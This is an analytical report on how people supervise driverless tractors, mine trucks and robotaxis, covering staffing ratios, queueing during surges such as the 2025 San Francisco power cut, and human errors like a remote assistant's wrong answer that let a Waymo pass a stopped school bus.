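In The Verge Today's *John deere autonomous farming ai machine vision kit*, Deere's Deanna Kovar explained why the company didn't want to alert the farmer every time: "this could be two in the morning". Waiting for the farmer could also keep the tractor idle for longer. Suppose a tractor makes ten false stops in a day. If the farmer handles them all and takes an average of 15 minutes to notice each alert and reply, the tractor loses two and a half hours, or about 34 acres at the rate Deere gave in 2022 of 325 acres in 24 hours. If reviewers clear each stop in 23 seconds, the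 tractor loses less than four minutes and the farmer gets no alerts.

Zima's rule of thumb is that a driverless tractor makes sense only if the farmer can leave it for at least two hours. Early users often couldn't. In 2024 the tractors his company supported spent very little time working because they "stopped for a lot of different things that maybe we thought it shouldn't". They did better in 2025, when seven customers covered 13,000 acres, and Zima saw five or more hours of running on almost half of about 70 autumn days. One farmer left his tractor working and went to his daughter's volleyball game. Zima is a dealer with tractors to sell, but even by his figures they ran for less than five hours on more than half of those days.

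Farmers have also changed their fields to suit the cameras. Hindman said in November 2025 that farmers were redrawing field boundaries so that the tractor met the wind at a better angle, because debris blowing across its path made it stop (Reichenberger, 2025, *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*). Driving directly with or against the wind helps, but Zima warned that a tractor with the wind behind it can drive in its own dust, repeatedly stopping and restarting. On such a day the farmer may do better to drive it himself.

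*Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms* models British crop farms, treating the farmer's time as a cost and assuming that nobody has to supervise the machines on site all the time. Full-time supervision would remove much of the saving, although the overall results hold if someone is present for up to half the time. California still requires an operator in the vehicle, so Deere does not sell its driverless system there. The model does not count interruptions by phone. But a farmer who drives out to the field for every third stop is also supervising on site, and the trips take additional time.

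### Other makers

Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, sells a kit that makes some Deere tractors driverless. Its trained staff watch the tractors from a remote operations centre and handle stops for obstacles such as a coyote or an irrigation pipe, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*. The farmer can get on with other work even when the obstacle is real, but gives up some control to remote staff who may not know, for example, whether the pipe is connected to anything.

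U.S. Sugar, a Florida sugar producer, leaves the decision to its own staff. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) reports that the company runs five driverless Deere tractors day and night, using a system from Autonomous Solutions Inc. One operator in a command station oversees several at once, as in a mine. The company has 255,000 acres and can pay someone to supervise overnight. Most of the farms Hindman had in mind can't afford that, as they have 3,000 to 5,000 acres and an owner who does much of the driving.

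Who answers when the tractor stops depends on who is selling the service and how large the farm is. The machine has little to do with it, since all three arrangements use Deere's 8R tractor.

Some farmers want to watch a driverless tractor as it works. Lisa Jackson, a vice president at CNH, which owns Case IH, writes in *Why trust, not novelty, drives automation adoption* that farmers testing the company's driverless tractors go straight to the front camera view to see what the tractor sees. Deere's customers can choose between watching live video and waiting for notifications, according to Ubergizmo, though a farmer who watches the video all afternoon gains very little by leaving the cab.

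### Experiments on supervising farm machines

Most of the experiments on this kind of supervision come from Danny Mann's group at the University of Manitoba. They deal mainly with sprayers and with what a remote supervisor needs to see.

Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, began by observing a sprayer operator at work. His attention moved among nine areas, and he spent only 39% of his time looking ahead of the sprayer, so a single forward camera would leave out most of what he looked at. These figures come from one operator on one machine, and the time he spent looking at something doesn't show how much he needed to see it.

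Several of the group's studies concern live video. Panfilov (2017), in *Determining the importance of real-time visual information for the remote supervision*, investigated how much it matters to a remote supervisor. He called the current level of automation on farms "supervised autonomy" because the machine still needs a person to supervise it. Folorunsho (2021), in *The influence of camera placement on the situation awareness*, builds on earlier findings that supervisors need real-time pictures to trust the interface, and examines how camera position affects what they can learn from the video. In a more recent experiment at Manitoba, participants detected errors more accurately with a video-based interface and found it easier to use, but did not respond significantly faster.

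Status indicators are still useful alongside the video. An indicator is probably the quickest way to learn that a nozzle has blocked or the tractor is low on fuel, if an engineer thought to measure it. Video helps with things nobody thought to measure, including most unexpected objects in a field.

The group has also tested ways to get a supervisor's attention, a situation closer to that of a farmer with a phone in his pocket. In *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann compared visual warnings combined with either sound or touch in 25 participants. In related work on the same two combinations, people without farming experience responded faster to sound, and preferences depended on whether the participants had farmed. Results from volunteers who have never farmed may therefore not apply to farmers.

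None of these experiments reproduces the task of Deere's reviewers, who see a few still pictures of a stopped tractor and have seconds to decide whether it may continue. The experiments also took place largely in simulation. Participants watching a screen in a laboratory are ready for an alert, but a farmer may be working on a combine harvester when one arrives.

Evidence from working farms is almost entirely missing. Deere has publicly said how long a review took in 2022, but not how many stops occur per acre, what share reviewers dismiss, or how often a dismissed stop involved a real obstacle. It also hasn't said how long farmers take to answer or how often they approve a detour that goes wrong. Western Australia publishes summaries of incidents with driverless mine trucks, but nothing comparable seems to exist for tractors. About 100 farms were using Deere's system in November 2025, so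 even a complete record would contain few serious errors, and a record with none would not yet be strong evidence of how rare they are.

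## How many machines can one person answer for?

The number of machines one person can serve depends on how often each one needs attention and how long each intervention takes. In 2022, John Deere's reviewers took about 23 seconds to clear a stopped tractor. At that pace, a few people could look after many tractors if each one stopped only a few times a day. The mine controller with about 25 trucks had far more to do for each machine.

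### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call that number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction effort is roughly the time she then needs to get it working well again, most of which is thinking that nobody can measure directly. Dividing one by the other, and adding one for the robot she is dealing with, gives

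fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot runs alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle at most 11 of them, since helping 11 would take up all her time.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time, which is how long a robot can run alone, with activity time, which is how long it makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. Their measurements of neglect time had been too high because, in practice, operators who did not trust a robot gave it short, easy goals and often redirected it before it got stuck.

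They tested the idea with races in which eight people competed for cash prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots to send through a maze in search of ten targets, and the researchers measured the average number of robots moving. People kept 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at any obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when they planned a route around nearby obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 of the planning robots moving. The same person with the same screen could run nearly twice as many robots in easier surroundings, which is a reason not to apply a ratio from a quiet suburb to a city centre.

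People also managed fewer robots at higher speeds, keeping 4.4 of the bouncing robots moving at the lowest speed tested and 1.6 at the highest. A company could therefore raise its fan-out by slowing its vehicles down, without making them any more capable. The races probably overstate what people can do for a whole shift, since the prizes were meant to make them try hard. In earlier trials with a flat payment, some volunteers had made little effort.

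### Vehicles that wait unnoticed

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting, either because she is busy with another vehicle or because she hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

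If the ten-minute robot waits a minute for attention each time, fan-out drops from 11 to 6.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission, changing the plans as events unfolded. Dealing with a problem took 82 seconds on average. A drone in the queue waited 35 seconds, but a drone whose problem the operator had not noticed waited 264 seconds. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%.

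The software came in four versions. The most automated one armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, and even with that version the waits cut the prediction by 36%. People struggled most with a version that showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They became absorbed in tidying the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. Earlier simulations they cite found that one person could control from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles.

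When a vehicle sends a request, the alert removes much of the longest wait, which is the time it takes the operator to notice that something is wrong. Requests don't help with missed questions, where the vehicle hasn't detected the problem either. The remaining wait is the time a request spends in the operator's queue.

### One queue for a whole fleet

Fan-out is a useful measure when each operator has her own set of machines. Waymo's remote assistants share one pool of requests, so a more useful measure there is the number of assistants a fleet needs. The example below uses an invented request rate because no robotaxi company in the Markey inquiry gave its own.

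Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send two requests an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. The fleet sends 6,000 requests an hour, which add up to 50 hours of work. If 70 assistants are on duty, they are busy 71% of the time on average. That is about as busy as they should be. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were occupied for more than 70% of the time. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo of several people sharing a group of robots also suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

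With a shared queue, only about one request in 200 would have to wait. If each assistant had her own 43 vehicles instead, she would be just as busy, but about two-thirds of requests would arrive while she was handling another, and the average wait would be about a minute. These figures assume that vehicles send requests at random times, independently of one another. In a large pool, bursts of requests from some vehicles then tend to be offset by lulls from others.

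Requests don't even out when one event makes many vehicles send them at once. Suppose that requests treble for 15 minutes. In that time 4,500 arrive and the 70 assistants can answer 2,100, which leaves 2,400 in the queue. A vehicle that joins the queue then waits about 17 minutes. When the rate returns to normal, the assistants can answer 8,400 requests an hour while 6,000 new ones arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another hour. The table shows how the same surge changes when one factor is different.

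| | Assistants' time in use on a normal day | Queue when the surge ends | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants, as above | 71% | 2,400 | 1 hour |
| 60 assistants | 83% | 2,700 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 100 assistants | 50% | 1,500 | 15 minutes |
| Each request takes 20 seconds instead of 30 | 48% | 1,350 | 12 minutes |
| Vehicles ask half as often, before and during the surge | 36% | 150 | 2 minutes |

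With ten fewer assistants, the queue gets only slightly longer but takes more than twice as long to clear, because clearing it depends on spare capacity. Answering faster helps more than adding 30 assistants, although people who hurry may make more mistakes. The company would need 150 assistants to avoid any queue, and 100 of them would have nothing to do in a normal hour.

A real queue would not grow this neatly. With 2,400 requests outstanding, most of the fleet would be waiting, and a waiting car doesn't normally send a second request. Cars would also resolve some questions themselves. But stopped cars get in the way of other cars, which may then need help too.

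A company can also reduce demand. Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and, if necessary, will call in more staff, transfer sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road prevents new requests but does little for cars that have already stopped in traffic.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

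Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, explained what had happened. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may first ask a person for a "confirmation check". Waymo had introduced these checks early on out of caution, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but their requests arrived in a "concentrated spike". The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

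The total amount of checking may not have been large. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the work would have totaled about 58 hours, which 70 assistants could finish in 50 minutes. So either the requests came very close together, or the checks took much longer than 30 seconds, or too few people were on duty. The 7,000 also covers only the junctions that cars got through, and cars that stayed stuck may have sent many more requests. Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the length of the waits.

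City officials questioned the company at a hearing on March 2, 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports in its summary that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and that the city's first responders moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That seems high for one city, since Waymo's entire fleet was about 3,000 two months later, so the figure may include repeat stalls by the same cars.

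The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that police and fire crews use to reach Waymo, so a blocked ambulance crew had trouble reaching anyone. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars, and called it an "operational management failure". The distinction is useful, though the software did contribute. Asking for confirmation at a dark traffic light is sensible for a single car. But when every car in a district follows the same rule, a power cut produces hundreds of requests at once, and somebody had to foresee that and staff for it. Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiment with Mitchell and is now at George Mason University, said the outage showed that regulators need rules for how robotaxi companies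 use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

The order in which assistants answer also matters. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If ten cars are stopped in a line and the assistants answer the car at the back first, it still cannot move, and the answer may be out of date by the time the other nine have gone. An assistant who sees one car at a time cannot tell which answer would free the others.

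Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". At the March hearing it also described further adjustments to the driving software, more training for the staff who answer the emergency hotline, and a triage system that puts urgent problems first.

The power-cut information is a good remedy for this particular surge, because staff no longer have to tell hundreds of cars separately that the district's lights are out, which is part of what each car needs to confirm. But fewer confirmation checks also mean more junctions where nobody reviews the car's reading of the scene, and the next surge may have a different cause. Koopman says in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that companies need a way to add remote staff quickly for widespread events such as a power cut or an earthquake. Waymo told the supervisors that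 it had a surge in requests, but would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. The 70 include the specialists who deal with collisions and the police.

Seventy people cannot drive 3,000 cars, so this ratio rules out the idea that people are secretly driving them. But it barely limits what the request rate could be, because that rate also depends on how long each request takes and how much of the time the assistants are busy. The ratio is therefore not proof that the cars handle "the vast majority of driving situations" without human input, as an investment newsletter quoted by Human Progress (2026) took it to be.

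Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds and the 70 assistants are busy without a break, they answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one per car every 21 minutes or 3 miles. If they are busy only 5% of the time, they answer 420 an hour, or one per car every seven hours or 57 miles. Both cases fit the published ratio of assistants to cars. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an assistant replies, so they send more requests than people answer.

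The fleet figure of 3,000 cars includes some that are charging or parked at any moment, and the rest are busier on a Friday night than on a Tuesday morning. A ratio of 43 across the whole day could be much higher at the busiest hour.

All seven companies that Markey wrote to withheld their rate of requests. Waymo called its rate a trade secret and said that the raw number is "not material" to how well the system performs. It also said that software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. May Mobility answered that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no standard way to count, so the numbers could mislead. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Waymo's letter gives the number of assistants and the number of cars, but lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. Two weeks later,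 the company declined to give the San Francisco supervisors a ratio.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says the refusals hide the cars' "true level of autonomy". The rate of help requests would be an imperfect measure of autonomy. As May Mobility points out, one company might count every request and another only those that a person answers. A low rate could also mean that the cars are overconfident. Koopman warns that tracking how often robotaxis ask for help is "counterproductive to safety" if it pressures developers to reduce the number.

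A better argument for disclosure is that a city could use the request rate, the average handling time and the number of staff on duty to repeat the calculation above and estimate how long its streets would stay blocked after a surge. San Francisco's officials had none of these figures for the night of the power cut.

### Staffing models

*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) presents a model that estimates how many remote operators a large fleet needs. Goodall expected companies to share operators among vehicles, because one operator per car would save money only if the operator earned less than a driver in the car. None of the state laws on remote operation that he reviewed required one operator per vehicle.

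Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, modelled a more demanding kind of help, which a vehicle requests before it reaches the difficult spot. Software simulates several ways the scene might develop and sends each one to a different operator. When the vehicle arrives, it uses the answer that fits. Simulating more scenes makes the vehicle safer, and sending the same scene to several operators can make the answers more accurate, but a single uncertain vehicle then creates several tasks at once.

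Requests that arrive in batches can require more staff than the same amount of work arriving one request at a time. In the earlier example, with an average of 50 busy assistants, the number of tasks in progress usually stays within about 7 of the average if requests arrive singly. If the same work arrives in batches of 20, and task lengths vary as queueing models usually assume, the average is still 50 but the typical swing grows to about 23. Nearly a fifth of the time, there would be more tasks than the 70 assistants could handle. With single requests, that would almost never happen.

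Daw and colleagues therefore set staffing by the probability that the work exceeds the operators' capacity. They treat the queue like water in a reservoir, which jumps up with each batch of requests and drains as operators finish their tasks. They concluded that, even with the driving software of 2019, remote centres would be substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. Their model allows the rate of requests to vary over the day and requests to be related to one another, which the simplest queueing models leave out. It could represent a power cut, but only with a realistic estimate of how many cars would need help.

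Remote driving needs far more people than answering questions does. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that 0.6 remote drivers per vehicle could complete every trip with almost no queue, but with fewer drivers, delays grew very quickly. One driver can serve more than one vehicle only by switching between trips, which limits how far the ratio can fall.

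Industry guidance is starting to cover staffing ratios. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, lists them, along with operational resilience, among seven elements for designing the centres that support driverless fleets.

### Ratios in China and elsewhere

The figures for China are second-hand. According to a newsletter that Human Progress quotes, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles because of concerns about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the rule. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, reportedly told investors in 2025 that it had reached one operator for every 20 vehicles and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of that year.

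The table sets these beside other numbers of machines per person, from experiments and from working fleets.

| Setting | Machines per person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze robots (Olsen and Wood) | 1.5 to 9.1 | Sets each robot's next goal |
| Simulated freight vehicles | About 1.7 | Drives them remotely |
| Driverless loaders at the Northparkes mine | 3 | Drives each one while it loads |
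| Haul trucks at a Western Australian mine | About 25, with a builder's help | Handles alarms, radio calls and stopped trucks |
| Pony.ai robotaxis, as reported for 2025 | 20 | Remote safety operator |
| Waymo robotaxis, February 2026 | About 43 | Answers requests from a shared pool |

The newsletter treats the gap between 20 and 43 as a sign of Waymo's lead. It may be, but the two numbers may also describe different jobs. An operator who must watch 20 cars for trouble could have a harder task than an assistant who answers for 43 and can ignore them all until one requests help. Neither company's ratio shows how many people would be available in the first 15 minutes of a power cut.

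## How good are people's answers to a machine's questions?

The staffing figures count a request as finished once somebody has answered it, even if the answer was wrong. Whether it is worth asking assistants depends largely on how often they answer wrongly, and none of the robotaxi companies has published that rate. The best-documented wrong answer is the one about the school bus in Austin.

### The bus on East Oltorf Street

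NTSB puts the incident at about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, in clear weather and daylight. The bus was heading west and had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and nothing dividing them, so drivers coming the other way had to stop too. The Waymo was one of these. Investigators give the order of events from video:

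1. The Waymo stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

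Until the fifth step, the Waymo had obeyed the law, while four drivers around it had not. It had stopped in the right place, but the assistant's answer caused it to do the wrong thing.

The account is preliminary, and it leaves out most of what would explain the error.

| Question | What investigators have said |
|---|---|
| Were the bus's signals on? | Yes, both the lights and the stop arms |
| Did the car move because of the answer? | It moved after the answer; they have not described how the software used it |
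| What pictures did the assistant see? | Nothing yet |
| How long did the assistant take? | Nothing yet |
| Why did the assistant answer "No"? | Nothing yet |

Some explanations for the assistant's answer seem less likely than others. Colour blindness is one, because Waymo tests its assistants for it and for spatial recognition. Lack of a US driver's license is another. Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant held one, but its concern was Waymo's overseas staff, who need only a local license, and this assistant was in Michigan. A slow connection also seems unlikely, because the bus stood still with its arms out throughout.

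The assistant may have seen cars driving past the bus on both sides and taken this as evidence that the bus was not loading. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars "prompted" the Waymo to ask its question, but investigators have given only the order of events, which doesn't establish that.

The wording of the question may also have contributed. The car asked in one question whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that either was false. An assistant who saw a school bus but not its lights would give the same answer as one who thought it was a city bus. If the software had asked what the lights and stop arms were doing, a wrong answer would at least have shown which fact the assistant got wrong. Whether the assistant could have answered "can't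 tell" is not public. That answer would have been a reason to leave the car where it was.

### The wider school bus investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened the first federal inquiry into Waymo and school buses in October 2025, after a case in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street beside a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

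Waymo said that a software fault had contributed to such incidents, in which a car might slow or stop for a bus and then carry on. The company updated its software on November 17, announced a recall in December, and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. It applied to software released between August 20 and November 5, 2025, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025). Those dates suggest that the fault was introduced in August, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May, so some of the violations may have happened before then.

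Footage from a bus camera cannot show whether a car moved because of a software fault or an assistant's wrong answer, because the car stops and then goes in both cases. Only Waymo's records would show how many of the other cars had first sent a question to an assistant, and the company has not published them. The January 12 incident is the only one in the series that investigators have publicly linked to an assistant. It also happened after the software update, which could not correct an assistant's answers. Better software would reduce the number of questions, but the remaining ones would probably involve scenes that are harder to judge.

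The school bus incidents continued. On November 24, NHTSA sent Waymo an email citing 19 that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By late January there had been about two dozen (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The NTSB then added another, from March 25, to its investigation (Talk1370, 2026, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

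On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo reported that every affected car had the fix. This is hard to reconcile with the public counts, since the Austin district had already documented 19 of its two dozen cases by November 24. Either NHTSA has learned of many more incidents since then, or it is counting only some of the earlier ones.

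Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations lead to citations only if someone detects them. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on people noticing violations.

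The company has described its changes as software improvements. It also met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", which should help its cars recognise a bus's signals without asking an assistant. In its announcements about the buses, the company has not addressed how assistants answer.

Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, and credits the Austin district with reducing human violations from more than 10,000 a year. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars do perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped buses each group meets, and neither side has given that figure. The NTSB's final report may help, but it could take until 2027 or 2028.

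### Earlier wrong answers

Waymo has admitted to giving a wrong answer at least once before. In 2021, one of its cars paused at a stop sign instead of turning into a street lined with traffic cones. An employee gave it a revised path, which Waymo later told CNN Business was "improper". The car made the turn and soon stopped again, blocking part of a lane. It then drove off just as help arrived, met more cones and called for help a second time, according to Engadget's *Waymo had to rescue an autonomous van*. The employee's answer seems to have moved the car from a harmless position to a worse one.

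Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* describes a more dangerous case, in which a Waymo ran a red light in response to a remote assistant's input. The details appear to match a crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024). In San Francisco in January 2024, a Waymo waiting at a junction moved off while the light was still red. It detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it. The report lists no injuries.

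That crash report does not mention a remote assistant. If it is the same case, a researcher searching federal crash reports for wrong approvals would have missed it and concluded that the software misread the light. As with the cyclist in Waymo's video, the car reacted to what it could see, but it did not catch the wrong answer about the light.

Three known cases are too few to estimate an error rate. If Waymo's assistants answer 420 requests an hour, the lower of the two earlier estimates, they answer about 3.7 million a year. It is implausible that people doing any task at that volume would make only one error a year, so there must be many more wrong answers, most of them probably harmless, such as choosing the slower of two lanes.

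When Senator Markey asked Aurora for every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed, the company listed none. It answered that its specialists only give information or advice and that the truck remains in control, but the assistant in Austin had also only given information.

### Why rare hazards are easy to miss

Most halted machines face no real danger, and this alone can make the people who review them less accurate. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered, partly transparent pictures, like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers came to expect none and stopped searching sooner.

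Suppose 1,000 driverless machines stop and ask whether they may continue, and 20 of them face a real hazard. That 2% hazard rate is lower than in the second of those conditions and higher than in the third. In the table, the assistant is assumed never to hold back a harmless machine.

| Hazards the assistant misses | Dangerous releases | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 99.8% |
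| 16% | about 3 | 99.7% |
| 30% | 6 | 99.4% |

An assistant who misses 30% of hazards releases three times as many machines into danger as one who misses 10%, yet their overall accuracy is almost the same. A supervisor who checked 50 answers at random would see only one real hazard on average, so could not tell the two assistants apart. Even the worse assistant catches 14 of every 20 hazards, so asking her is much better than releasing every machine.

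Later experiments led Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) to conclude, in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, that people facing rare targets become more willing to answer "nothing there", rather than less able to see. Several attempts to change this willingness failed, but it worked to give people short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. Remote assistants normally get neither common targets nor immediate feedback, since most requests are harmless and an assistant who has released a car moves on to the next request.

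Haste may explain part of the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People had pressed "nothing there" out of habit and noticed the mistake a moment later. Wolfe's group replied that people still often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves. But an undo button is easy to add, and a stationary car could wait a second or two for a correction before acting on an answer.

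Results from volunteers looking at artificial pictures may not apply to a trained assistant looking at a street. The best evidence that professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists saw the same cases in a session where half showed cancer.

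Even so, the task differs from remote assistance. A tumour is small and hidden, while a school bus fills much of the picture and the car has already asked about it. Miss rates for a direct question may therefore be well below 30%. Approving a path is more like searching for a tumour, because the car may not have pointed out the danger, such as a pair of legs behind a parked lorry.

### Leaning towards the machine

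The other well-known problem is automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine suggests without checking it properly. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the evidence and described two kinds of error. People overlook a problem because the machine did not raise it, or they follow the machine's advice even though other information in front of them shows it is wrong. Both novices and experts made these errors, and training or instructions did not reliably prevent them. People checked automation less when other tasks competed for their attention, as they normally do for a mine controller.

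*Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled experiments on software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision about 26% more likely than no advice. That figure is an increase over the error rate without advice, not the share of bad advice that clinicians followed. The effect would tend to be larger for a remote assistant, who depends on the vehicle for nearly everything she sees, whereas the clinicians could usually look at the same evidence as the software.

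Automation bias does not explain the Austin answer very well, though. The car had stopped, and its question suggested that it was facing a bus with active signals, so an assistant biased towards the machine would have said yes. The prevalence effect is a better explanation if the cars often ask this question about parked buses or buses with their signals off, because "No" would then be the usual answer. Waymo has not said how often that happens.

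Automation bias matters more when a vehicle proposes a plan. Suppose the van draws a path around the lorry on the assistant's screen and she only has to press "yes". She has approved many like it, and finding a reason to refuse takes more work than agreeing. A designer could ask her to mark whether the oncoming lane is clear before the path appears. That would take longer, but she would have to form her own view before seeing the van's plan.

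### What happened when pilots had to consent

The closest experiment to having people approve a machine's plan took place in aviation. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. The aircraft's automation proposed how to carry out the instructions and was supposed to act only if the pilot agreed. Each descent contained a hidden conflict. Either the instruction contained goals that could not all be met, or the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out wrongly.

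The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse on the second type, and missed the conflict most often when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the difficulty of predicting what it would do next.

The van has an equivalent of both. The first would be a plan to pass the lorry and turn left just beyond it, when there isn't room to do both. The second, which would be harder to spot, would occur if the assistant approved a path past the lorry and the software also used her approval to stay in the oncoming lane and pass a second parked vehicle 40 metres further on. Showing on the screen where the approval ends would help, as would requiring a new approval at the second vehicle.

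It is uncertain how far the pilots' results apply to remote assistants. The pilots were highly trained, had been flying the descent and knew what had happened so far, whereas an assistant starts with a stationary picture of a street she may never have seen. But unlike an aircraft, which keeps descending while its pilot thinks, the van can wait. That should remove much of the time pressure, unless the company pushes assistants to answer quickly, which it might do because shorter answers clear a queue faster. Aurora says that it measures its specialists' efficiency as well as their performance, but does not say how it weighs the two.

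### Experiments with remote operators

Laboratory work gives some idea of how long an assistant needs to take in a traffic scene. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between one and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged the cars' speeds. They placed the cars better with longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed judgments were still improving at 20 seconds.

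These participants stood in for drivers taking back control of an automated car, but an assistant who joins a scene has the same problem. In the earlier example of the parked lorry, the assistant took six seconds, which would leave her with an incomplete idea of where the other cars were and a poor idea of how fast they were moving. Waiting for 20 seconds would not solve this, because a car doing 30 mph covers nearly 270 metres in that time and what she learned first would be out of date. She can judge whether the lorry is parked, because that doesn't change, but the van is better placed to measure the speed of oncoming traffic.

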